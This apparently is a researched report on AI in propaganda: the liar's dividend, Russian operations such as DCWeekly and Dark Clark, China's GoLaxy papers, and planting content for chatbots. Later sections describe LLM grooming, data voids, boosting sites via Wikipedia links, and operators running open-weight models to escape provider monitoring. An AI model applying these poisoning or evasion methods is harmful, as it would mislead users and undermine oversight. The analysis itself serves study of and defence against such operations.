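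The chatbot was mostly a stunt to draw foreign attention to an election without real opposition, and it attracted coverage abroad. It probably cost very little. But like Explosive Media's videos, it got some of its coverage because it was new.

None of these opposition projects tried to pass off a synthetic person as a real one. Audiences knew the voice or face was artificial and could judge the message by the party, newsroom or leader behind it. An established organization can rely on its reputation in this way more easily than an unknown movement can.

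### The liar's dividend

Many weak groups influence outsiders by showing what others have done to them. When soldiers burn villagers' homes, the villagers may have no spokesman and no money, but one of them may have filmed it on a phone. The video's value depends on outsiders believing it is real.

Generative AI makes that belief easier to attack. The American legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a wrongdoer gains when people know that convincing fakes exist. A general who appears in a genuine recording can call it a deepfake. The general only has to leave enough people unsure, which requires neither AI nor proof.

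Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real misconduct by politicians from either a written report or video. The researchers invented the politician's replies and varied which one participants saw. In some, the politician called the story false and stressed how hard it had become to know what was true. In others, the politician tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents for the story. For comparison, some participants saw an apology or no reply.

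Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician after a written report, including among people from the other party. They also worked better than an apology or silence. They had little or no effect against video evidence. The claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

The weak result for video is encouraging for groups that depend on footage. It also suggests that written testimony is easier to dismiss, which is a problem for groups that cannot film, such as prisoners. But the study appeared in February 2024, so its participants answered before realistic video generators were widely available. People who now see synthetic video every day may be more likely to believe that a real clip is fake.

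The experiments also concerned American politicians, about whom many participants already had opinions. They did not test how foreigners respond to a clip from an unfamiliar war. Such viewers know neither the accused nor the person who filmed the clip, and may find it easier to disregard.

Governments have already tried to dismiss real video as AI-generated. On 2 September 2025 the United States attacked a boat that it said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, and President Trump published footage of the strike. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was AI-generated and cited an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. Reuters found no evidence of manipulation in its initial checks. Venezuela's use of the tactic against a great power shows that the liar's dividend does not always favor the stronger state.

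On the same day, reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said the video was probably AI-generated, although the White House had already indicated that it was real and showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

Both denials failed quickly because large news organizations had a reason to check the videos immediately. A clip from a remote village may go unchecked for weeks, or indefinitely. The dividend is therefore probably larger for those who harm people the press rarely covers.

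Sympathizers can make real events easier to deny by fabricating footage of them. In May 2025, an AI-generated video of an Israeli attack on the airport in Sanaa, Yemen's capital, circulated online. EBU Spotlight's *AI-generated video of attack on Sanaa airport based on genuine photo* (2025) traced it to an authentic photo that the airport's director had posted. Some posts showed the video and photo side by side with credits to Reuters, and one version carried the logo of a Qatari television network. The attack was real, and there was authentic evidence of it. Whoever made the video may have wanted to draw more attention to the damage, but it gave anyone who wished to deny the attack a fake to point to.

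### Being noticed and being believed

A group's gains and losses from AI depend on what it needs from its audience. Trolls and fans who want to make a terrorist famous need only attention, and a joke that shows a bomber sitting in a football stadium can get it even though viewers know the scene is fake. AI has almost no downside for these people, although their success does not necessarily help the armed group they celebrate.

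A movement that documents massacres or torture needs to be believed, sometimes by a court. AI can reduce the work of translating testimony or hiding a witness's face. But even one fake picture among a hundred real ones could hurt the movement more than this helps, because opponents will use the fake to discredit the rest.

Islamic State needs publicity for its attacks, and it needs people to believe its claims of responsibility. That may be one reason its official media have been more cautious with AI than its supporters have. The Venezuelan newsrooms met these needs separately, using AI for the presenters while people gathered the facts.

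Once an audience has seen enough fakes from other people, a group's opponents can credibly dismiss its real material as fake, even if the group refuses to use AI. This effect is known as the liar's dividend.

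## Russia's AI-assisted operations

Russia already has the money and trained staff that most armed groups and opposition parties lack, and long practice at hiding where a story came from. Unusually detailed records of two Russian operations show what AI adds to these advantages. For one, researchers saved nearly everything that a fake American news site published before and after it began using AI. For the other, OpenAI could read what the operatives typed into ChatGPT.

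### A fake news site stops copying

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DCWeekly.org, which posed as a Washington news site and used fictitious journalists, belonged to a Russian influence operation. It existed mainly to make invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, look like American reporting. One story claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated the claim.

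DC Weekly published little more than a dozen of these fabricated stories. To look like a working news outlet, it surrounded them with thousands of ordinary articles taken from elsewhere. At first the operators copied these articles word for word, largely from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original source's name with DC Weekly's. From 20 September 2023, new articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as other outlets' same-day reports, but the wording was different. One included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News.

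In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) treated the switch as a natural experiment, comparing what came before and after a change they did not arrange. They analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit, RT | Fox News, Russian state media |
| Daily output (busier months before AI = 1) | 1 | 2.4 |
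| Average topic diversity of an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The site published less in the two months before it switched to AI, which would have made AI's effect look larger than it was. Wack and colleagues therefore compared the AI period with the busier months before that slowdown and found that daily output was still 2.4 times as high with AI.

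AI probably increased output because the operators could otherwise copy only from the few outlets that already had the slant they wanted. Rewriting an article takes more work than copying it, but a language model let them use mainstream reports by adding the slant. One article still contained the model's note that the text favored "Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". Other leftover notes show that the model scored possible stories for importance. For example, a Fox News report about alleged abuses at the US tax agency received a 75. The operators presumably used the scores to choose what to publish.

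### Wider coverage and equal persuasion

Wack and colleagues measured topic diversity with a statistical model that estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if the whole article belongs to one topic, and it rises as the text spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 before AI to 0.45 after, which they call almost twice as high, although the increase is 55%. They found lower diversity before AI for every number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

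This is weaker evidence of a broader site than it first appears, because the average measures the mix of topics within each article. A site with one article each on football, taxes and Syria would score zero if each article kept to its subject. The longer list of sources is better evidence that coverage widened.

A second program scored articles from June and October 2023 for guns and crime by estimating how well a description such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each one. The increase remained after Wack and colleagues accounted for articles about Israel and Ukraine, so war reporting after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October does not fully explain it. However, Fox News may publish more about crime than the earlier sources did. Wack and colleagues accept that the change of topics could have been an unintended result of adopting AI.

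They also tested whether the articles persuaded people. They showed 880 American adults randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older articles raised it slightly more, but chance could explain the difference. Ratings of the site's credibility differed between the two periods by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

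The AI rewrites persuaded readers about as well as articles written by people at other outlets. But the experiment used only ten articles from each period, so it could have missed a modest difference. Unlike the participants, real readers also had to find the site first. Planted stories made up a tiny share of the site, so the sample consisted mostly or entirely of background articles. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI would have improved the yacht story.

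The output figures have limits too. Wack and colleagues had no inside view of the operation, and they acknowledge that something besides the software, such as the number of staff, may have changed at the same time. They also had no figures for what the articles cost to produce. The study measured how much the site published but not how many people read it. Publishing in volume may serve purposes other than reaching readers, though. Russia's Pravda network, for example, may be trying to influence chatbots that draw on the web.

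### What became of the network

The operators lost little more than one website through the exposure. Within months, The New York Times reported on several sites that posed as news outlets from other American cities and worked the same way. The operators could buy another web address and have a model quickly fill the new site with articles. AI made the network easier to rebuild, which may have mattered more to its sponsors than the extra articles it produced.

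The security company Recorded Future calls the network of AI-written sites CopyCop, while Microsoft uses the name Storm-1516 for a wider operation that also spreads staged videos. In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop had added at least 200 websites since March. Its operators had also begun running versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on their own servers, so OpenAI could no longer stop them by closing accounts.

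The best-known person in the network is John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia and ran hundreds of news sites with AI. In November 2026 hackers published data from his devices, which reporters from the German newsroom CORRECTIV and the Russian outlet The Insider examined. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with government ties, financed Dougan's work. His case therefore does not prove that individuals can now do the work of states. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes the same hack as a record of the rise and fall of a Russian "disinformation asset".

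The operation was still active that month. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an article from a little-known outlet, reports that the operation spread false claims about three Democrats before the US midterm elections. Earlier targets included Kamala Harris, the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar and Germany's Greens. The operation had survived nearly three years of public exposure. This is good evidence that it can last, but does not show that its false stories changed any votes.

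### A research center with real employees

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that relied much more on people. OpenAI named it Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region.

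The operatives used the Clark persona to hire researchers in Latin America and pay their salaries. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote up the results, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. OpenAI worked out who was in charge from reports that the operatives wrote with ChatGPT. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) recounts that the operatives discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire, which outside observers would have had no reason to do.

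Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center published more than 60 articles. The local staff appear to have produced most of its original content. It is not obvious why Russia would pay for honest research on the Indian diaspora. The operatives may have wanted the center to earn a reputation before they used it for propaganda, but OpenAI closed their accounts before it became clear whether that would work.

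The method is older than generative AI. OpenAI compared the center to a supposedly independent news site run in 2020 by people linked to the Internet Research Agency.

### Fake voices and school events

The operatives also spread hoaxes, and these had more visible effects than the center's articles. In Ecuador, fake audio clips imitated the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In May 2026, during protests against Bolivia's government, another clip seemed to feature a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government officially denied the claim.

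The denial shows that officials took the rumor seriously, but it is only rough evidence of how many people had heard it. A government facing protests has good reason to deny such a story before people start hoarding water.

In the most successful hoax, the operatives posed as Lima's regional education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led Ukrainian nationalists around the time of the Second World War, and many Poles hate him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи*, a Ukrainian article that relays other outlets' accounts, adds that the emails announced an invented national day of cultural and linguistic diversity and asked for 10 to 15 minutes of activities. The deception came out only after about two months and an inquiry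 from Ukraine's embassy.

At least one Peruvian school held such an event, according to a local news outlet. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish outlet then covered it. Afterward, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The email to schools in Lima had helped stir up an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, whose governments are allies against Russia.

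BlackSeaNews describes a similar trick in Ecuador. Schools received instructions to hold a ceremony pledging loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, founder of the American military contractor Blackwater. Some complied, and the education minister condemned it.

The operatives used ChatGPT for some of this work, having it draft fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). However, they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the DCWeekly study, told NPR that these "Russian underlings" had wanted a shortcut, and that it helped get them caught.

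OpenAI did not say which organization was responsible. The operatives asked ChatGPT about Politology, the successor to part of Yevgeny Prigozhin's network, far more often than about any other Russian organization. They also took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had already linked that story to Politology, but the operatives also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claim is poor evidence. BlackSeaNews states the connection to Politology as fact, but OpenAI does not.

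### OpenAI's scale from 1 to 6

OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, which rates operations by how far their messages spread from the accounts that first posted them. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

| Category | How far the message gets | Example |
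|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Fake accounts that talk mostly to one another |
| 2 | Several platforms without spreading further, or several communities on one platform | Comments by an Iranian operation, October 2026 |
| 3 | Real users on several platforms | Promotion of a fake think tank, August 2026 |
| 4 | News outlets | Articles by the same Iranian operation |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
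| 6 | A change of policy, other concrete action or a call for violence | None that OpenAI has reported |

NPR attributes the high rating to the Polish politician's public reaction to the school event. Johnson also mentions the fact-checks and official denials. These reactions are easier to confirm than the operatives' own claims of impact, which OpenAI warns "cannot be taken at face value" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

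Few of the operations that OpenAI tracks rise above 1 or 2. Most rely on fake social media accounts with no real followers, so their posts go almost unseen. A Chinese operation against American data centers, which OpenAI exposed in June 2026, did not spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Nimmo, who by then worked for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not solve the operators' main problem, distribution. The 30 operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years fit that explanation, since those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

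Dark Clark could have earned its rating of 5 without persuading many people. A story that one politician repeats to a small following could rate 5, while a rumor that a million people believe could rate 3 if no journalist or politician mentions it. The Polish politician may already have held the same view of Bandera's supporters for years. The rallies that the Internet Research Agency got Americans to stage were a more concrete result than a politician's comment, but they are not evidence of changed votes either.

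### A think tank made of copied articles

Six weeks before announcing Dark Clark, OpenAI exposed another supposed research organization. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be in Israel and listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Its "sovereignty index" praised Russia and criticized Western countries.

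The Burke Institute copied other people's work instead of paying researchers. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies. The site attributed a paper on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. An article about Germany called the *Ampel* (traffic light) coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. The article looked like an ordinary machine translation, and a good language model would have avoided the mistake. OpenAI's models had not written the site's articles.

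The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts and comments that promoted the institute, and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian. Most of the posts got few views, but the operators' Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category 3 on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures the impact of influence operations.

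Jessica Brandt, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, found at least three current or former experts from her own organization on the institute's list of experts. None of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings, and its website stayed online. Its links to the operatives remain unclear. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the accounts in Russia.

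| | Burke Institute | Social Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Source of most articles | Copies of other people's work | Paid local researchers |
| Main use of ChatGPT | Promotional posts and comments | Reports to superiors |
| OpenAI's rating of the campaign | Low 3 | 5 |

Dark Clark was rated 5 rather than 3 because of the hoaxes, not because real researchers were hired. No politician is known to have responded to the center's articles. The staff made the center look more genuine than the Burke Institute, and they had nothing to confess if a journalist called. It is not known whether this would have given Russia more influence.

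### What AI contributed

AI's contribution is clearest at DCWeekly, where it helped the site publish more without making its articles less convincing. AI also made the site easy to replace. For a fabricated story to spread widely, someone still had to think of one that Americans would repeat, and other outlets had to carry it. The wider network had been placing stories in media in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt, and AI did not create those contacts.

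AI was less important in Dark Clark. OpenAI says this operation and an Iranian one it exposed the same day "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". People could have written the emails to schools, and an actor could have recorded the Bolivian clip. AI probably saved time and improved the Spanish, which matters to a small team working in a foreign language.

Money is also only a partial explanation. The Lima hoax cost very little once someone knew how Peruvian schools receive instructions and how Poles feel about Bandera, so an exile group or a small firm with the same knowledge could have tried it. But most operations fail, and a state can pay people to keep trying for years. A small group may run out of money, or its members may go to prison, before a hoax succeeds. AI makes each attempt cheaper for Russia, which was already willing to make many.

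This conclusion depends heavily on what OpenAI can see, which includes what operators type into its own products but not their use of other companies' products. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an OpenAI report, mentions an operator whom OpenAI had banned in 2024 and whose later work Anthropic caught. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used other companies' tools to make videos. Politology has paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to an investigation that Lautman cites, although nobody has tied those subscriptions to Dark Clark. The scripts for Dark Clark's audio clips do not show whether a person or a program read them aloud. The operatives may have used AI for more of their work than OpenAI could observe.

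OpenAI also cannot see most payments or conversations outside its products, such as orders a superior gives by telephone. The hack of Dougan's devices revealed who paid him, which no AI company could have learned from his prompts alone. OpenAI finds only operators who use its models and give themselves away, so a careful team that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and writes its reports by hand would not appear among the 30 operations. The published cases may therefore make AI look less useful to Russia than it is.

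## China, the United States and control over what chatbots say

Russia's hoaxes in Lima and La Paz took a few inventive people and some local knowledge, which an exile group could also have. Such a group would find it much harder to build a database like the one described in a Chinese company's leaked papers, which has about 23 million household records from Taiwan. It would also find it much harder to match the power of the handful of mostly American companies that decide how the most popular chatbots answer political questions.

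### The GoLaxy papers

In April 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee received a link to papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company with nearly 1,000 employees. The state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes 399 pages, mostly in Chinese, with technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. An employee angry about pay and working conditions apparently leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). According to the papers, GoLaxy has worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. Former US officials told the Times that American intelligence had information confirming this.

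GoLaxy calls its main product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The system collects posts from Chinese and Western platforms, uses them to profile individuals, and follows what those people argue about. It is then supposed to write replies for invented personas to post, supporting Beijing's position in a style that suits the reader.

The files on Taiwan are the most detailed. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that they cover 170 politicians, 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic organizations. They also include household records from sources closed to the public, about as many as Taiwan has people. One project sorted people who appeared in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 key people in each category. Another created at least 100 virtual characters who could hold scripted conversations in Mandarin, English or Hoklo (Taiwanese).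 A small group could imitate the characters with an ordinary chatbot, but it would struggle to get the household records.

GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong during the dispute over the National Security Law of 2020, which reduced the city's freedoms, and then spread messages that played down opposition to the law. This was two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it is an example of large-scale profiling rather than generative AI. Some reports have blurred the difference. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* says that GoLaxy built personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and allegedly used them in Hong Kong and before Taiwan's election of January 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released that model a year after the election.

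The papers do not show that any of this worked. In December 2023 GoLaxy recommended messages that could exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters, but it is unclear whether GoPro ever wrote and posted propaganda automatically. Former officials and experts disagree about whether the effort made any difference. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing opposes, stayed in power but was weaker afterward. GoLaxy also kept profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, but US officials saw no evidence that it had run an operation in the United States.

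The clearest result in the papers is a failed campaign during the pandemic, when GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, hoping to raise support for lockdowns. Public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon the policy.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, and called The New York Times's information "misinformation". It described itself as an independent business that relies mainly on open data. But after the newspaper contacted it, GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website. The deletions make its independence hard to believe, but they do not confirm the papers' claims about its technology. A company that wants to sell a propaganda system to the state has an obvious reason to exaggerate the system's capabilities.

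GoLaxy is also one firm among many. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026) traces the industry's growth to the Communist Party's fear of public anger. In 2016 the central government made every government unit responsible for responding quickly to online criticism, and even hospitals and tax bureaus now buy monitoring services. These domestic customers support companies that can then try their products abroad, and no armed group or exile movement has a similar domestic market.

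The same companies find foreign platforms difficult. They can't have critical posts deleted there, as they can at home, and people who know foreign languages well are scarce. To avoid detection, each GoLaxy persona posts from one device, with a stable internet address, in one time zone, so every additional persona takes more work. Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy struggled to create personas on Facebook and complained of limited funding. If a company with a thousand employees has this much trouble, a group of ten probably won't do better with the same method.

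### Cartoons about electricity prices

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns aimed at Americans that got almost no response. The operators of the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips blaming AI data centers for ordinary families' rising electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted the results on X, with links to real news stories and hashtags that few Americans were likely to search for, such as #capacityauction.

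The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", used cartoons to attack American trade policy. The cartoons had to show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. One of the campaign's operators called its accounts a "water army", Chinese slang for commenters who flood a platform. Related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI gave this campaign the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale.

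OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centers and the second campaign attacked the company directly. That would give it a reason to exaggerate the campaigns' success, but it reported that most posts got little or no engagement.

The operators' choice of ChatGPT is surprising because OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so they had to disguise their location, and OpenAI could read everything they typed. The model also refused when they asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident abroad. Other Chinese operators avoid OpenAI's monitoring and the model's refusals by running Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, which also keeps them out of OpenAI's reports.

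### Taiwan's local elections

Chinese operations seem to find a larger audience in Taiwan, where they can write in their own language. Before the local elections of 28 November 2026, Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, to the company. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a republished Reuters report, gives details of 2,400 of them. Nearly three quarters openly listed China as their location. Meta removed the reported accounts and said that most had no followers and none had posted about the elections.

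That description hardly fits another 260 or so accounts that Taiwan flagged to Meta. According to an internal Taiwanese report, they had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly attacking DPP politicians and policies. The videos drew 2.35 million interactions, an average of about 1,100 each, which is a sizable number in a small country.

CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026), published after the vote, gives an even larger count of more than 25 million views for posts from 100 suspected accounts, or roughly one view for each person in Taiwan. The researchers, from the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab, only suspect a link to China, and it is unclear how much of the material AI produced.

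The operators seem to have learned to build an audience before they try to influence it. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026), a New York Times article published in Portuguese, describes fake accounts that start with food, animals, celebrities or sexual images. A Taiwanese official told Reuters that such accounts later criticize the government and finally say they are too disappointed to vote.

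There is also direct evidence of AI writing for this audience. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm that still contained part of its AI prompt. The prompt asked for an article of at most 500 words for Taiwanese readers, in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the post's editing history.

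Taiwan is weaker than China, and AI is helping China publish more. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports the Taiwanese government's count of more than 2.5 million disputed or false items from China in nine months, a rise of about 48%. None of these sources shows that the campaign changed votes.

### How someone can shape a chatbot's answers

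Chatbot users arrive with a question and often trust the reply. Anyone who could change those replies would not have to find readers, as someone running a persona does, and so would avoid the problem that has held back most of the operations described so far.

The company that makes a model has the most direct control. It can train the model to avoid a subject or to favor one side, and a government with authority over the company can insist on this. The company can also give the model instructions in every conversation that users do not see. Instructions are quicker to change than training, so a company could alter its chatbot's politics within hours.

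Outsiders have to influence a chatbot through the texts its model uses. A government can finance news outlets whose articles end up in the model's training data or among the pages the chatbot looks up while answering. Outsiders can also set up websites mainly for the programs that collect this material, a practice researchers call large language model (LLM) grooming. Articles planted in training data compete with a huge amount of other text and have no effect until a company trains its next model. A page that a chatbot looks up can affect an answer the same day, but only while the search tool keeps returning it.

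China's models are the best-known example of developers controlling what their chatbots say. At a Washington event in March 2026, Jamil Jaffer, who heads George Mason University's National Security Institute, said that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi give answers on Taiwan closer to the Chinese government's view than American models do. They also avoid the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Jaffer cautioned that the models differ from one another, according to the event transcript, FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026).

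This control does not reach every political opinion. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four leading models, found that DeepSeek favored China but also rated some Western leaders highly. One likely reason is that the model learned from a great deal of Western text, whose influence its makers can only partly correct. John Mark Dougan, who ran AI-written fake news sites from Russia, has complained that the models he used had too much Western bias and needed training "from the Russian perspective". The United States may thus gain some influence through chatbots without its government doing anything, because so much of the text online is in English.

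Exporting a model spreads its maker's views but can also weaken the maker's control. Jaffer worries that American companies that build products on cheap Chinese models may not notice a slight slant in them. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, for example to discuss Tiananmen, which people who use DeepSeek's own chatbot can't do.

### What chatbots cite and repeat

Several groups have measured how often chatbots pass on state propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false claims from Russia's Pravda network. Joseph Bodnar of ISD looked for citations of Russian state media. In *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security research institute, looked more widely for state-aligned outlets. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM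 Outputs* (May 2026), Greene and Shapiro tried to correct weaknesses in such tests.

| Study | Chatbots or models | Questions about | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 | 15 false claims | 33.6% of answers repeated the claim |
| ISD | 4 | The war in Ukraine | About one in five queries led to citations of Russian state media |
| FDD | 3 | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | More than half of answers cited state-aligned outlets |
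| Greene and Shapiro | 5 | Subjects of Kremlin propaganda | Much lower rates than earlier small studies suggested |

FDD's result depends on which outlets count as propaganda. *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*, a CyberScoop opinion article by the study's author, uses Al Jazeera as its main example, reporting that chatbots cited it in response to 70% of neutral questions about Israel and Gaza. Qatar finances Al Jazeera, but the network does a great deal of original reporting from the region. A chatbot that cites it is not necessarily repeating propaganda, and a chatbot can also cite a Russian outlet to explain what the Russian government claims.

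FDD's explanation for the citations is more useful than its total. Many established newspapers block AI companies' programs from their websites, while state-financed outlets welcome them. A small state can gain from this, as Qatar apparently has. But Qatar is very rich, and it had been paying for Al Jazeera since the 1990s, long before people used chatbots to follow the news.

The results of ISD's test depended heavily on the company. Bodnar said that ChatGPT performed worst and that Gemini did well, often warning users to consult reputable sources. Questions biased toward Russia's position brought up more Russian state media than neutral questions did, while the language of the question made little difference. All four companies had access to much the same internet, so the differences between their chatbots must come largely from how the companies chose and ranked sources.

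### Does the Pravda network work?

The Pravda network is the largest known attempt to plant material for chatbots. It only copies Russian news agencies, officials and pro-government influencers. In 2025 it had 182 domains and subdomains and published at least 3.6 million articles a year, according to Re: Russia, a site that analyzes Russian politics, which summarized the early research that year.

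Few people read the network's content. Its websites attracted about 1,000 visitors a month, and its 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 subscribers each. The sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails. For these reasons, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network's content was meant for machines.

NewsGuard's test is the best-known evidence that the method works. NewsGuard put each of 15 false claims to ten chatbots in three ways, for a total of 450 responses. The chatbots refuted the claim in 48.2% of responses and gave no answer in 18.2%. In 56 responses, or about 12%, they linked to a Pravda site. Some of these links appeared under correct answers. One chatbot said that Trump had not ordered the closure of an American base in Greece, but then listed three Pravda articles containing the false claim that he had.

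These figures show that Pravda pages got into some answers, but not that Pravda caused the false ones, because a chatbot could have found the same claims in the outlets that Pravda copies. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how false stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516 reach chatbots after many fringe sites repeat them, even though no one is targeting the chatbots. NewsGuard's questions also made errors more likely. Only one of the three versions asked neutrally whether a claim was true, while the others implied that it was at least partly true or asked for information to confirm it.

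Greene and Shapiro object that earlier tests used few questions, without a clear explanation of how they were chosen, and did not account for how much a model's answers vary. With a larger, automated test, they found that models seldom repeated Kremlin arguments or cited known propaganda outlets, especially when the questions resembled ordinary searches for information about Ukraine. Their result is the better guide to what most users see today. However, they tested different models more than a year after NewsGuard did, so some of the difference may be because companies had fixed the problem.

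Ukraine may also be an unusually difficult subject for propagandists because so many reliable sources write about it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* cites an earlier study in which Russian attempts to manipulate search engines worked best on conspiratorial searches, where there was little authoritative material. Researchers call such gaps data voids, and there must be many more of them in small languages and on neglected conflicts.

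### Could a weak actor do the same?

The Pravda network looks inexpensive to run. A French government agency traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the network copies its articles automatically. A small group with one good programmer could probably run a modest version and use a language model to write the articles.

Publishing articles does not ensure that chatbots will use them. Bodnar knew of no case in which a chatbot had cited any of Dougan's hundreds of sites. Pravda has found ways to make its pages look more important. In 2025 researchers found that Wikipedia, which AI companies use for training, contained 1,907 links to Pravda sites, although almost half were in the Russian edition.

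Data voids, topics on which little has been published, are probably a weak actor's best opportunity. A rebel group that publishes the only detailed English account of fighting in a remote district doesn't need millions of articles to influence chatbots' answers. Neither does a village that documents a massacre, and its account would be worth citing. But the government they oppose can publish on the same subject, and it usually has a news agency and official websites that chatbots may treat as more reliable.

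### The owner's last word

The owner of a chatbot can undo most planting if it wants to. Bodnar pointed out that researchers and AI companies know the Pravda sites, and suggested ranking them lower or labeling them instead of removing them. Re: Russia objects that new domains appear faster than anyone can block them. This is a weakness of blocklists, but a company can also favor sources with an established reputation, which a week-old website lacks. However, this also harms honest newcomers, such as a village trying to publicize a true story.

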